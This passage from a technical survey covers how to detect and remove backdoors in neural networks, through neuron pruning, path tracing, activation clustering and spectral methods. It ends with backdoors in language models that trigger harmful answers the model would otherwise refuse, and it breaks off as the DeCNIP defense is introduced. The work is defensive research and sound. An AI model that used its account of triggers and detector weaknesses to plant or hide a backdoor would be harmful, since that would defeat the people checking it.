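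Lin and colleagues gave defenders five times as many clean images as the other two groups did, so a shortage of clean data can't explain the last column. They used a variant of ResNet-18 with a different layer order. They suggest this is why Channel Lipschitz Pruning did poorly, since that method computes its score only where batch normalization follows a convolutional layer. They attribute the uneven results of fine-pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning to a failure to locate the backdoor neurons.

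The differences in clean accuracy were larger on Tiny ImageNet, where the undefended networks averaged 56.2%. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced the average attack success rate to 0.02%, but clean accuracy fell to 32.2%. Fine-pruning kept clean accuracy at 52.1% but left the attack success rate at 65.1%, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning kept 52.9% and left 40.2%. With Channel Lipschitz Pruning, the attack still succeeded 86.0% of the time, but a defender who could measure only clean accuracy would have picked it over the other three because it kept 56.0%.

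## Tracing whole paths through the network

Scoring single neurons doesn't show how the trigger's signal gets from the input to the output, which matters when clean and triggered inputs share a neuron. In the toy network with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-s+4t)$ and $z = h_1 - h_2$, the class signal $s$ and the trigger signal $t$ both pass through $h_2$. Pruning $h_2$ cuts both paths through it, while setting only the weight of 4 to zero cuts just the path from $t$.

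Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, similarly argue that detectors of unusual inputs that read activations layer by layer often ignore how neurons in different layers are related. Their method follows paths with one neuron from each layer, and they tested it on adversarial examples, unfamiliar images and noise, but not on backdoors. The number of such paths is the product of the layer widths, so three layers of 100 neurons give a million paths. A defender therefore needs a rule for choosing which paths to examine.

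Some evidence suggests that backdoors leave traces in the relations between layers. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons whose activations rise and fall together, and found short-cuts from the input layers to the output layers of backdoored networks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) illustrates this with two ResNet-18 networks. In the backdoored one, the most prominent loop of co-firing neurons includes a short-cut between shallow and deep layers. Ranking neurons individually can't reveal such a short-cut, although co-firing alone doesn't prove that the shallow neurons drive the deep ones.

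### Two definitions of a path

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CatchBackdoor*, build a path from the neurons with the most influence on the loss. Let $a_{i,j}(x)$ be the activation of neuron $j$ in layer $i$, averaged over its output grid if the layer is convolutional. The neuron's contribution is the gradient

$$\xi_{i,j}(x) = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x, y, \theta)}{\partial a_{i,j}(x)},$$

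where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on input $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\theta$ are the network's weights. A neural path consists of the $k$ neurons with the largest contributions in each layer, together with the connections between them. With $k = 1$ it is a single chain, and Jin and colleagues normally use $k = 3$.

A neuron can be on this path without firing. In the three-neuron toy network, where $z = h_1 - h_2 - 4h_3$, the backdoor neuron $h_3$ outputs 0 on a clean input. It still has the most influence on the score, because the score's gradient is −4 with respect to $h_3$, compared with 1 for $h_1$ and −1 for $h_2$. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, multiply the gradient by the activation instead, which gives $h_3$ a contribution of zero. Their method measures how much each neuron contributed on a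 given input. The plain gradient also picks up neurons that would matter if they fired, which is useful when searching for a backdoor with clean inputs.

Khakzar and colleagues also warn against finding paths by pruning everything that seems unnecessary for an answer. Removing an active neuron changes the inputs to the next layer and can activate a neuron that was dormant. They built a pruning procedure to demonstrate this, and about 69% of the neurons it kept had been dormant on the original image, compared with about 8% for an existing method. A path that gives the right answer after pruning may therefore differ from the one the network used before pruning.

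An active path, by contrast, is a chain of connected weights from an input feature to an output, as Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2025) define it in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*. A weight of zero breaks the chain, as does a ReLU neuron that outputs zero for a particular input. Paths that carry only a bias don't count, because they give no information about the input features.

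A neuron can be on a path under one definition but not the other. On a clean input, $h_3$ is on a neural path because its gradient is large, but it is not on any active path. For language models, *SafeSeek* (2026) uses the related idea of a circuit to isolate a small part of the network that carries a backdoor.

### Searching for the backdoor's path

*CatchBackdoor* tests whether a finished model has a backdoor. Jin and colleagues first posted the paper in December 2021 and last revised it in July 2024. They call the neural path of a clean input the benign path and the path of a triggered input the trojan path. In their experiments, clean images with different labels had different paths, while triggered images had much the same path regardless of content. They reasoned that a search starting from any benign path should therefore end at the same trojan path.

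The search goes as follows:

1. Run a clean image through the network and find its benign path. Random noise can replace the image if the defender has no clean data.
2. Increase the contributions of the neurons on the path, find the path again, and repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
3. In each layer, select the neurons that appeared most often during these rounds. Together they form the estimated trojan path.
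4. Compute the gradient of this path with respect to the input, which gives an estimated trigger $\hat t$. Add half of it to the starting image and keep the pixel values between 0 and 255.
5. Do this for many starting images and see how the network classifies the results.

Jin and colleagues show one search on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, with a BadNets backdoor whose target label is 9. The search starts from an image classified as 0. By the eighth round, the most influential neuron in the fifth layer has changed from neuron 68 to neuron 3, but the network still predicts 0. After 30 rounds, the most influential neuron in every layer matches the real trojan path, and the network classifies the generated image as 9.

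To judge the whole model, they calculate the label change rate. For $N$ generated images $x'_1, \dots, x'_N$ it is

$$\text{LCR} = \max_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_n) = c\right],$$

the share of generated images that receive the most common label. If it exceeds 50%, they consider the model backdoored and that label the likely target. In a clean ten-class network, the generated images should spread over several labels. Jin and colleagues tested 50 clean and 50 backdoored models and found that this threshold separated them well.

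The 50% rule assumes that the search converges on one path. Jin and colleagues state this as a proposition but support it with experiments rather than a proof. It also depends on their threat model, which has one trigger and one target label.

### Do these paths control the output?

Jin and colleagues tested whether neural paths affect predictions by replacing one path with another. They took 500 clean images, set the top path of each image's original class to zero, and inserted the values from the top path of a different class. On LeNet-5, this changed the prediction to the chosen class for 96.6% of the images when that class was 1, 94.2% when it was 5 and 86.2% when it was 9. In a control with randomly selected neurons, about 10% of predictions matched the chosen class, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

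The test used clean images and ordinary classes, so it shows only that a few neurons in each layer can control an ordinary prediction. Jin and colleagues infer from this that a backdoor's target label also has its own path.

The figures may also overstate the importance of the earlier layers. Jin and colleagues print two example paths for inputs classified as 2, and both end in neuron 2, which suggests that the paths can include the output neuron of the predicted class. If the replacement test also transferred that neuron's value, some of the predictions would have changed automatically.

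A second experiment compared the path found by the search with the path of real triggered images. Jin and colleagues used LeNet-5 networks with five different backdoors and measured the overlap

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of neurons in both paths divided by the number in at least one of them. The overlap rose during the search and levelled off at about 0.6 after the 35th round. It reached a similar level from a clean image, from noise and from an image out of another dataset.

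Two paths of eight neurons that share six have an overlap of 6/10. So when the paths are the same size, an overlap of 0.6 means the search found about three quarters of the real path, and about a quarter of the neurons it selected were wrong. The overlap rises during the search, and different starting points give similar results, which supports the claim that the search moves towards the trojan path.

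The overlap doesn't show that the backdoor needs the shared neurons, because nobody removed them in this experiment. Some of the overlap may also have little to do with the backdoor. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found that filters in the lower layers of an image network serve all classes, while most neurons in the higher layers are active mainly for one class. Two unrelated paths could share neurons in the lower layers, so a match in a higher layer is better evidence.

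With an overlap of 0.6, the estimated path would be a poor guide for pruning, which would miss a quarter of the real path. Detection needs less accuracy because the estimated path only has to produce images that set off the backdoor. Jin and colleagues also repair networks by retraining them on these images instead of pruning the path.

### Where the search works and where it fails

Unlike Neural Cleanse, *CatchBackdoor* doesn't assume that the trigger is small. Jin and colleagues compared the two on BadNets triggers from 3 by 3 to 22 by 22 pixels, and Neural Cleanse failed once the trigger reached 10 by 10. On CIFAR-10, *CatchBackdoor*'s label change rate fell from 93.6% for the smallest trigger to 70.2% for the largest, which covers almost half of the image. On handwritten digits, it fell from 87.4% to 56.2%, which is not far above the 50% threshold for detection.

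The method also worked without clean data. When it started from random noise instead, the label change rate averaged about 73% across three networks and four attacks. Jin and colleagues trained other backdoors to evade their detector, and the rate stayed above 85%. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the rate ranged from 78.8% to 90.2% for three attacks.

Clean-label attacks were harder, and K-Arm, another trigger-reconstruction method, sometimes did better against two of them. Jin and colleagues suspect that the critical path is less closely tied to the target label in these attacks. They also found that label change rates tended to be lower in deeper networks, which they attribute to redundant neurons that can be about as active as the neurons on the path. Redundancy also caused trouble for single-neuron scores, and following a path evidently doesn't remove the problem.

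*CatchBackdoor* missed the Marksman attack, which has many target labels. Jin and colleagues think this attack creates several trojan paths, so the search has no single path to converge on. Yet they report a rate of 89.2% for a BadNets attack that gives every class its own target label. Images generated from different classes should then get different labels, and no label should reach 50% overall. The figure makes sense if they counted each class separately, but the rule they define doesn't do this.

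Jin and colleagues also ran *CatchBackdoor* on 200 age and gender classifiers from a public collection. *CatchBackdoor* and two older detectors agreed that three were suspicious. Nobody knows whether an attacker tampered with these three models, and the researchers point out that a network can acquire a trigger-like pattern without any attack.

### From active paths to feature contributions

In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) use active paths to find a trigger and remove its effect. The defender has the model and a dataset that contains triggered samples, but doesn't know which samples are triggered. The method relies on a ReLU network being linear in a small neighbourhood of almost any input.

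For a given input, applying ReLU in layer $l$ is the same as multiplying by $D_l$, a diagonal table with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. In a network with $L$ layers of weights $W_1, \dots, W_L$, the number that goes into the output neuron is

$$h(x) = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1\, x + \beta_0 = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j.$$

The constant $\beta_0$ collects the effects of the biases. A sufficiently small change in $x$ leaves the same neurons active, as long as none of them is exactly at its threshold. The coefficients $\beta_j$ then stay the same, so each one equals the gradient of $h$ with respect to feature $x_j$. Multiplying out the tables shows how this relates to paths:

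$$\beta_j = \sum_{\text{active paths } p \text{ from } j}\ \prod_{w \in p} w.$$

Each active path from feature $j$ adds the product of its weights. For sample $i$, Høyheim and colleagues define the contribution of feature $j$ as

$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\, x_{ij}.$$

The toy network with the shared neuron has no biases, so the contributions add up exactly to the score $z$:

| Input | Active neurons | $\phi_s$ | $\phi_t$ | $z$ |
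|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class A | $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, class B | $h_2$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Triggered, class A | $h_1$, $h_2$ | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Triggered, class B | $h_2$ | −1 | −4 | −5 |

Clean and triggered inputs from class B activate exactly the same neuron, so a list of active neurons doesn't distinguish them. The contribution of $t$ does, because it is −4 for both triggered inputs and 0 for both clean ones.

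With biases, the contributions no longer add up to the score. Høyheim and colleagues' 2026 formula omits $\beta_0$, which the 2025 paper includes. In the three-neuron network, where $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2t - 1)$, the trigger gets a contribution of −8 even though $h_3$ lowers the score by only 4. The difference of 4 is in $\beta_0$. $\phi$ can still be used to compare groups of samples, but it isn't always the amount by which a trigger changes the output.

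### Finding a trigger in network traffic

Høyheim and colleagues tested the method on intrusion detection, where a classifier labels records of network traffic as benign or malicious. Their network has 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The dataset has about 1.9 million records from simulated attacks on a small company, and roughly 3% are malicious.

The trigger uses the time-to-live value, a number in each packet that limits how far the packet can travel. The highest value in a record is normally between 62 and 64. Høyheim and colleagues raised this to 66 in 1% of the data, half of which was malicious, and relabelled the malicious half as benign. In a second experiment, the trigger also set the lowest value to 61.

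To find the trigger, they calculate all 121 contributions for every record that the network predicts to be benign. They compress these lists with kernel principal component analysis, which here compares the directions of the lists rather than their lengths. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then groups records that lie close together. They treat the largest cluster $C_0$ as normal behaviour and compare every other cluster $C$ with it, one feature at a time:

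$$d_j = \left(\operatorname{mean}_{i \in C}\, \phi_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \in C_0}\, \phi_{ij}\right)^2.$$

An analyst should inspect the features with the largest differences. Activation clustering, by contrast, groups samples by their activations in the final hidden layer, so it doesn't identify particular input features.

In the first experiment, the highest time-to-live value had the largest difference. The smaller cluster contained 3,233 records, all with a value of 66, and only three triggered records fell into the normal cluster. When the trigger used two features, both stood out, but the separation was less clean, with 430 triggered records in the normal cluster, about 12% of all triggered records in the two clusters.

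These clusters don't prove that triggered records use separate neurons. A contribution can change because $\beta$ changes, which requires different active neurons, or because the feature has a different value. In the toy table, the class B inputs differ only in the value of $t$. Høyheim and colleagues note that clean and triggered records might use all the same paths, so their repair considers only the common ones.

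### Cutting the path at the input

Once an analyst identifies the trigger features, the defender can remove the backdoor without retraining. This is appealing for network traffic, where pruning whole neurons failed in an earlier study.

The defender runs the suspicious and normal records through the network and notes which weights connect to active neurons for each record. Høyheim and colleagues treat this entire pattern of weights as one path, and keep only patterns that occur more than 50 times in a cluster. They then compare the patterns and set to zero the weights that lead from the trigger features into the typical paths of the suspicious cluster. They also remove those features' weights that neither group uses. All the changes are between the input and the first hidden layer. In the toy network, this would set the weight of 4 to zero, which restores the correct answer for all four inputs.

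The table shows the percentage of records that the network classified correctly before and after the repair.

| Trigger | Traffic | Clean, before | Triggered, before | Clean, after | Triggered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Malicious | 91.34 | 5.19 | 90.91 | 90.91 |
| | Benign | 99.48 | 99.98 | 99.50 | 98.90 |
| Two features | Malicious | 90.91 | 0.00 | 90.91 | 90.48 |
| | Benign | 99.57 | 99.99 | 99.71 | 99.96 |

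The repaired networks recognised malicious traffic almost equally well with and without the trigger, and clean accuracy over all records rose slightly in both experiments. Every nonzero percentage for malicious traffic is a multiple of 1/231, which suggests that the test used 231 malicious records. The fall from 91.34% to 90.91% would then represent a single record.

A defender who knows that the time-to-live value is the trigger could also delete that feature from the input. Cutting selected weights is better only if the network needs the feature for clean traffic, and Høyheim and colleagues say that analysts don't usually consider time-to-live important. They did not compare the method with other defenses, so the experiments don't show how much the path analysis adds to identifying the feature.

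It is also unclear how well the repair would work on images. A column in a table of traffic data has the same meaning in every record, whereas a sticker can appear anywhere in a photograph, on pixels that show ordinary objects in other images. The 2025 paper does not define active paths for convolutional or transformer layers. Høyheim and colleagues think the method could be extended to convolutional networks, but it currently requires ReLU or a similar piecewise linear activation function.

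The researchers caution that the results come from one synthetic dataset and from backdoors they planted themselves. The contribution differences were smaller with two trigger features than with one, so triggers spread over more features may be harder to find. The defender also needs data in which the trigger occurs often enough, so the method doesn't work in the common case where a model is downloaded without its training data.

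Even when a cluster stands out, the method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from a correlation in the data. A classifier trained on clean records might rely heavily on time-to-live values if they differed between benign and malicious traffic in that dataset. An analyst who knows the network has to decide whether such a pattern is plausible.

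## Recognising poisoned samples by their activations

A defender can also separate poisoned inputs from clean ones by their activations, without removing any neurons. This relies on the separation assumption in its cluster form: the activations of poisoned and clean inputs form separate clusters. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) calls this latent separability.

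### Splitting each label in two

Activation Clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, works on a training set that may be poisoned and needs no trusted data:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample.
3. Group the samples by label.
4. Compress each activation vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of each other.
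5. Split each label's samples into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that the total squared distance from each sample to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
6. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters whether or not the data are poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. Chen and colleagues tried three tests on poisoned and clean versions of ten classes.

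The most reliable test is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and then use it to classify the removed samples. The drawback is the extra training run. Let $l$ be the number of removed samples that the new network assigns to their training label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other label. The new network should classify a stop sign labelled "speed limit" as a stop sign, so a ratio $l/p$ below 1 indicates poison. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

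Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation, but clean and poisoned classes can split in similar proportions. Some clean digit classes split 30/70, while a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29/71. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that scores overlapped much more for triggers that work on networks nobody had poisoned. Many sets of clean images had higher scores than sets that included triggered images.

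Splitting samples by their activations can be very accurate when poison is present. On MNIST with 10% poisoning, it put 99.97% of the samples on the correct side, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews with a signature as the trigger. Every digit was a target in the MNIST test, so these figures don't include a false-alarm rate for labels without poisoned samples.

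The defender can then delete the poisoned cluster and retrain, or relabel its samples with their source class and continue training. Relabelling repaired an MNIST network with 33% poisoning in 14 epochs, while training from scratch took 80. The error rate over clean and triggered digits together fell from about 33% to at most 1.6% in any class.

### Why a small group changes the spread

Tran and colleagues score each sample along a single direction instead of forming clusters. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activation vector of sample $i$, $\hat R$ the average vector for its label, and $v$ the direction in which the vectors vary most. This direction is the top singular vector of the table of differences $R(x_i) - \hat R$. The outlier score is

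$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring samples from each label, and retrains the network.

The method works if $v$ points from the clean samples towards the poisoned ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the label, $\Delta$ the difference between the clean and poisoned means, and $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ the covariances of the clean and poisoned groups, which describe how each group spreads. The covariance of the whole label is

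$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^T.$$

The last term adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along $\Delta$ and none in directions orthogonal to it. If this added variance is large compared with the ordinary spread, $v$ points closer to the direction of $\Delta$. The overall mean stays close to the clean majority, so the poisoned samples lie far from it and get high scores.

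Tran and colleagues prove that the groups are separable if neither has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction and

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Clean and poisoned samples are separable here if, for some cut-off, less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples lie above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples lie below it. With 5% poisoning, the guarantee requires the means to be about 11σ apart. Even then, nearly as many clean samples can lie above the cut-off as there are poisoned samples in total. But the guarantee holds for any distribution with these variances, and a much smaller shift can be enough in practice.

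Ten invented points in two dimensions illustrate this. Eight clean points have a mean of (0, 0), and two poisoned points, at (1, 5) and (−1, 5), have a mean of (0, 5). The mean of all ten is (0, 1). The horizontal variance is 1.4 and the vertical variance is 4.6, of which the gap between the two means contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4. The top direction is therefore vertical, and each point's score is the squared difference between its vertical coordinate and 1. The table also shows the results after multiplying every horizontal coordinate by 3, and after a correction explained below.

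| Points | Score | Score after stretching | Score after stretching and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (2, 0), (−2, 0) | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| Clean (1, 1), (−1, 1) | 0 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Clean (1, −1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Clean (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Clean (0, −1) | 4 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Poisoned (1, 5), (−1, 5) | 16 | 9 | 33.3 |

In the original version, the poisoned points have by far the highest scores. The proven condition requires a squared distance of 45 between the means, but here it is 25. Removing the three highest-scoring points, 1.5 times the number of poisoned ones, deletes both poisoned points and one clean point.

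Stretching raises the horizontal variance to 12.6, so the top direction becomes horizontal. Two clean points now have the highest scores, although the vertical distance between the poisoned and clean points hasn't changed.

In the 2018 tests on CIFAR-10, the top direction usually separated the poisoned images from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean images of one label. One removal step often deleted all the poisoned images, and retraining brought the attack success rate to within about one percentage point of the rate for a clean network. In the worst case in their main results, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time.

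The method always discards some clean data. With a limit of 500 poisoned samples per label, it removes 750 images from each of the ten labels. If only one label is poisoned, at least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean.

### Correcting for the spread of clean data

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that, in real networks, the poisoned group often differs from the clean one in a direction with little variance, while the direction with the most variance reflects ordinary differences between clean images. They therefore whiten the data, rescaling the activations so that clean samples vary equally in all directions.

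In the stretched example, the clean variances are 13.5 and 0.75. Dividing each coordinate by the square root of its clean variance gives the clean points a variance of 1 in both directions, and the poisoned points stand out again (last column of the table). Whitening with the covariance of all ten points would instead give the whole set a variance of 1 in every direction, so no direction would stand out.

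A defender doesn't know which samples are clean, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which is designed to recover the clean mean and covariance even if a small share of the data is corrupt. The estimator requires many more samples than dimensions, but the CIFAR-10 network had 4,096 activations for about 5,000 images per label. SPECTRE therefore first keeps only the $k$ directions with the most variance. No fixed $k$ worked in every test, because one attack required at most 55 directions and another at least 85, so the method tries several values and picks the one that gives the highest average outlier score.

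After whitening, sample $i$ has the vector $\tilde h_i$, and its score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^T Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened data. With $\alpha = 0$ every direction counts equally, and with a very large $\alpha$ only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which gives more weight to directions with unusually high variance without ignoring the others.

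The table shows attack success rates in percent after retraining on CIFAR-10, for a single-pixel trigger and for a wave pattern. The target label has 5,000 clean images.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| Pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
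| Wave | 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 0.4 |
| Wave | 250 | 96.1 | 96.8 | 93.3 | 0.1 |
| Wave | 125 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 88.9 | 0.0 |

With 125 pixel-poisoned images, the two older defenses made the attack more successful, because deleting clean images from the target label increases the poisoned share. SPECTRE removed 124 of the 125 poisoned images when it whitened with a robust covariance estimate, 51 with the ordinary covariance, and none without whitening.

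The comparison is somewhat unfair to Activation Clustering. Hayase and colleagues identified the poisoned cluster for it, but then removed only a random sample from that cluster, 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned. A real defender would delete the whole cluster. All three methods also benefited from being given the number of poisoned images.

SPECTRE did less well in an outside test. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tried it against an attack on distillation, which condenses a training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poisoned samples on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10. On a third dataset its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though it searched only samples with the target label.

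### Rare poison and mixed classes

Both older methods depend on the quantity $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, which is the variance that the shift adds in Spectral Signatures and, in Activation Clustering, the amount by which k-means lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centres when it gives the poisoned samples their own cluster. K-means can also split the clean samples in half along their widest direction. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ in that direction, this lowers the average by about $0.64s^2$. Isolating the poisoned samples is therefore the better split only if the shift is larger than about $2.7s$ at 10% poisoning, or about $8s$ at 1%.

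Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the samples with one label, which can be much larger than the poisoned share of the whole training set. In CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set is 500 images, about a tenth of the images with the target label. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models of program code succeeded 100% of the time with 1% poisoning. The way the attacker distributes poisoned samples over the labels affects how hard they are to find.

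A clean class with natural subgroups creates a similar problem. Two equally sized subgroups whose means are a distance $d$ apart add $d^2/4$ to the variance. If 5% of the samples are poisoned, their mean has to be about $2.3d$ from the clean mean to add as much.

Chen and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The clusters still separated poisoned from clean samples with an F1 score of 99.7%. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and poisoned it with images of cars, and their method removed every poisoned image.

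Chen and colleagues think this works because the network never has to distinguish a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label, so their activations stay close together. It must still distinguish a 7 from a 4, and the poisoned 4s keep some features of their original class. This explanation doesn't cover subgroups that differ for other reasons, such as photographs from two different cameras. The tests used at least 5% poisoning, so they don't show what happens when a mixed class contains only a few poisoned samples.

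### Checking inputs while the model is in use

The owner of a finished model has no poisoned training set to cluster, but can compare new inputs with clean ones. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, do this for text classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters. They record the outputs of every transformer block on a small clean dataset and assume that each neuron $i$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. For a new text $x$ with activations $r_i$, the score is the share of neurons in their normal range:

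$$\mathrm{NAS}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_i - \mu_i| \le 3\sigma_i\,\big].$$

$N$ is the number of output neurons in all the blocks, which is 12 × 768 = 9,216 for this version of BERT. If the Gaussian assumption is right, about 25 of these neurons have activations outside the range on an average clean text. A low score means that many more do, which makes the text suspicious.

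Yi and colleagues tested four attacks on four datasets, with 20% of the training data poisoned. Their detector's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.958, compared with 0.861 for a detector based on distances between activation vectors. Detection was weaker for some triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, at 0.87 and 0.89 on one set of film reviews.

The default threshold in BadActs wrongly flags 20% of clean texts. BadActs pulls the unusual activations in flagged texts back into a normal range and then classifies the texts. If it rejected them instead, 20% would be far too many false alarms. Clean accuracy averaged 93.1%, against 94.3% for models without a backdoor, and the attacks still succeeded 23.9% of the time. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 10% raised the attack success rate to 27.2%.

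Other detectors have far lower reported false-alarm rates, though on different tasks. DetectViT's is 0.17% on images. When Høyheim and colleagues clustered feature contributions in the one-feature network-traffic experiment, none of the about 38,600 records without the trigger fell into the suspicious cluster.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, compare predictions instead of activations. They fine-tune a copy of the model on mislabelled clean data, so that it loses its accuracy on the ordinary task but keeps the backdoor. They treat an input as suspicious if this copy makes the same prediction as the original model, especially if a second copy, fine-tuned on correct labels, makes a different one. Against an attack that warps CIFAR-10 images, the method detected over 97% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged less than 1% of clean ones.

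### Separate clusters without separate neurons

Poisoned samples can form a cluster even if every neuron's activation is normal. Suppose two neurons have nearly equal activations on clean inputs, such as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Two poisoned samples give (1, 3) and (2, 4). Each value also occurs on clean inputs, so neither neuron is dormant, and both would be within the normal ranges used by BadActs. But the difference between the activations is about 0 for clean samples and 2 for poisoned ones, which separates the groups completely.

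Spectral Signatures would miss this, because the six points vary about four times as much along the clean diagonal as across it. Whitening solves the problem by stretching the data along the direction in which clean samples hardly vary. Pruning either neuron would remove a signal that the network uses for clean inputs.

The reverse case is the extra neuron from the first section, which outputs 3σ only when the trigger is present, while the other 400 neurons vary with standard deviation σ. If 10% of the label's samples are poisoned, the extra neuron's variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 9σ² = 0.81σ², below the σ² of every other neuron. Spectral Signatures would therefore score samples along a different direction, and SPECTRE might discard this neuron's direction before whitening. Pruning could remove the neuron without affecting clean inputs.

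Even a clear separation in the last hidden layer doesn't show that the trigger's signal took a different path through the network. The final layer computes each label's score directly from this layer's activations $a$. The target label $t$ beats the correct label $y$ only if

$$(w_t - w_y)\cdot a + b_t - b_y > 0,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the final layer's weights and biases. A correctly classified clean image gives a negative value here, and a successful trigger makes it positive. The activations must therefore change, whichever neurons carried the signal in earlier layers. Comparing the same images with and without the trigger in this layer partly measures the change of predicted label.

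Activation Clustering avoids this problem by comparing samples under one label, but the clusters can still reflect the samples' original classes. Chen and colleagues found that the poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lay close to clean images of those digits, so the ordinary detectors for these digits could have produced much of the separation. Some of the separation was already present in the raw MNIST pixels. Clustering them assigned 90.8% of the samples to the correct cluster when a third of the data was poisoned.

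Clean-label attacks are a harder test because the poisoned images belong to the target class. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in nine such tests, including three with only 62 poisoned images, where Activation Clustering found at most five. This suggests the separation doesn't depend on a wrong label. But the attacker had also altered these images to make them harder to classify, which could have set them apart regardless of the trigger.

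## Language models: which components carry the trigger

Researchers designed fine-pruning and most neuron scores for image classifiers with ReLU neurons and a fixed list of labels. Language models work differently. Like vision transformers, they have attention heads, MLPs and a residual stream, but they process tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of image patches. Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model predicts the next token from the activations at the last token so far.

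Most recent language models use a gated MLP. For an input $x$ from the residual stream, it computes

$$h = \phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,h,$$

where $\phi$ is usually SiLU, $\phi(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. ReLU turns −1 into 0, but SiLU turns it into −0.27, so a neuron is almost never exactly silent. The product can also have either sign. A neuron that outputs 3 on half of the clean inputs and −3 on the other half has a mean of 0 without being dormant, so fine-pruning's ranking by mean activation doesn't carry over directly.

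Language models output text rather than a label, which makes a backdoor's success harder to measure. Many backdoors make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and researchers usually have another model judge the answers. For these backdoors, clean inputs include both ordinary questions and harmful requests without the trigger.

Studies of language models have found few components that serve only the trigger. The evidence fits the different-strength and separate-cluster versions of the separation assumption better than the separate-neuron version.

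### DeCNIP: damping a few neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, published in July 2026, introduces a defense called DeCNIP. It builds on a comparison of how backdoored versions of two chat models process benign requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger.

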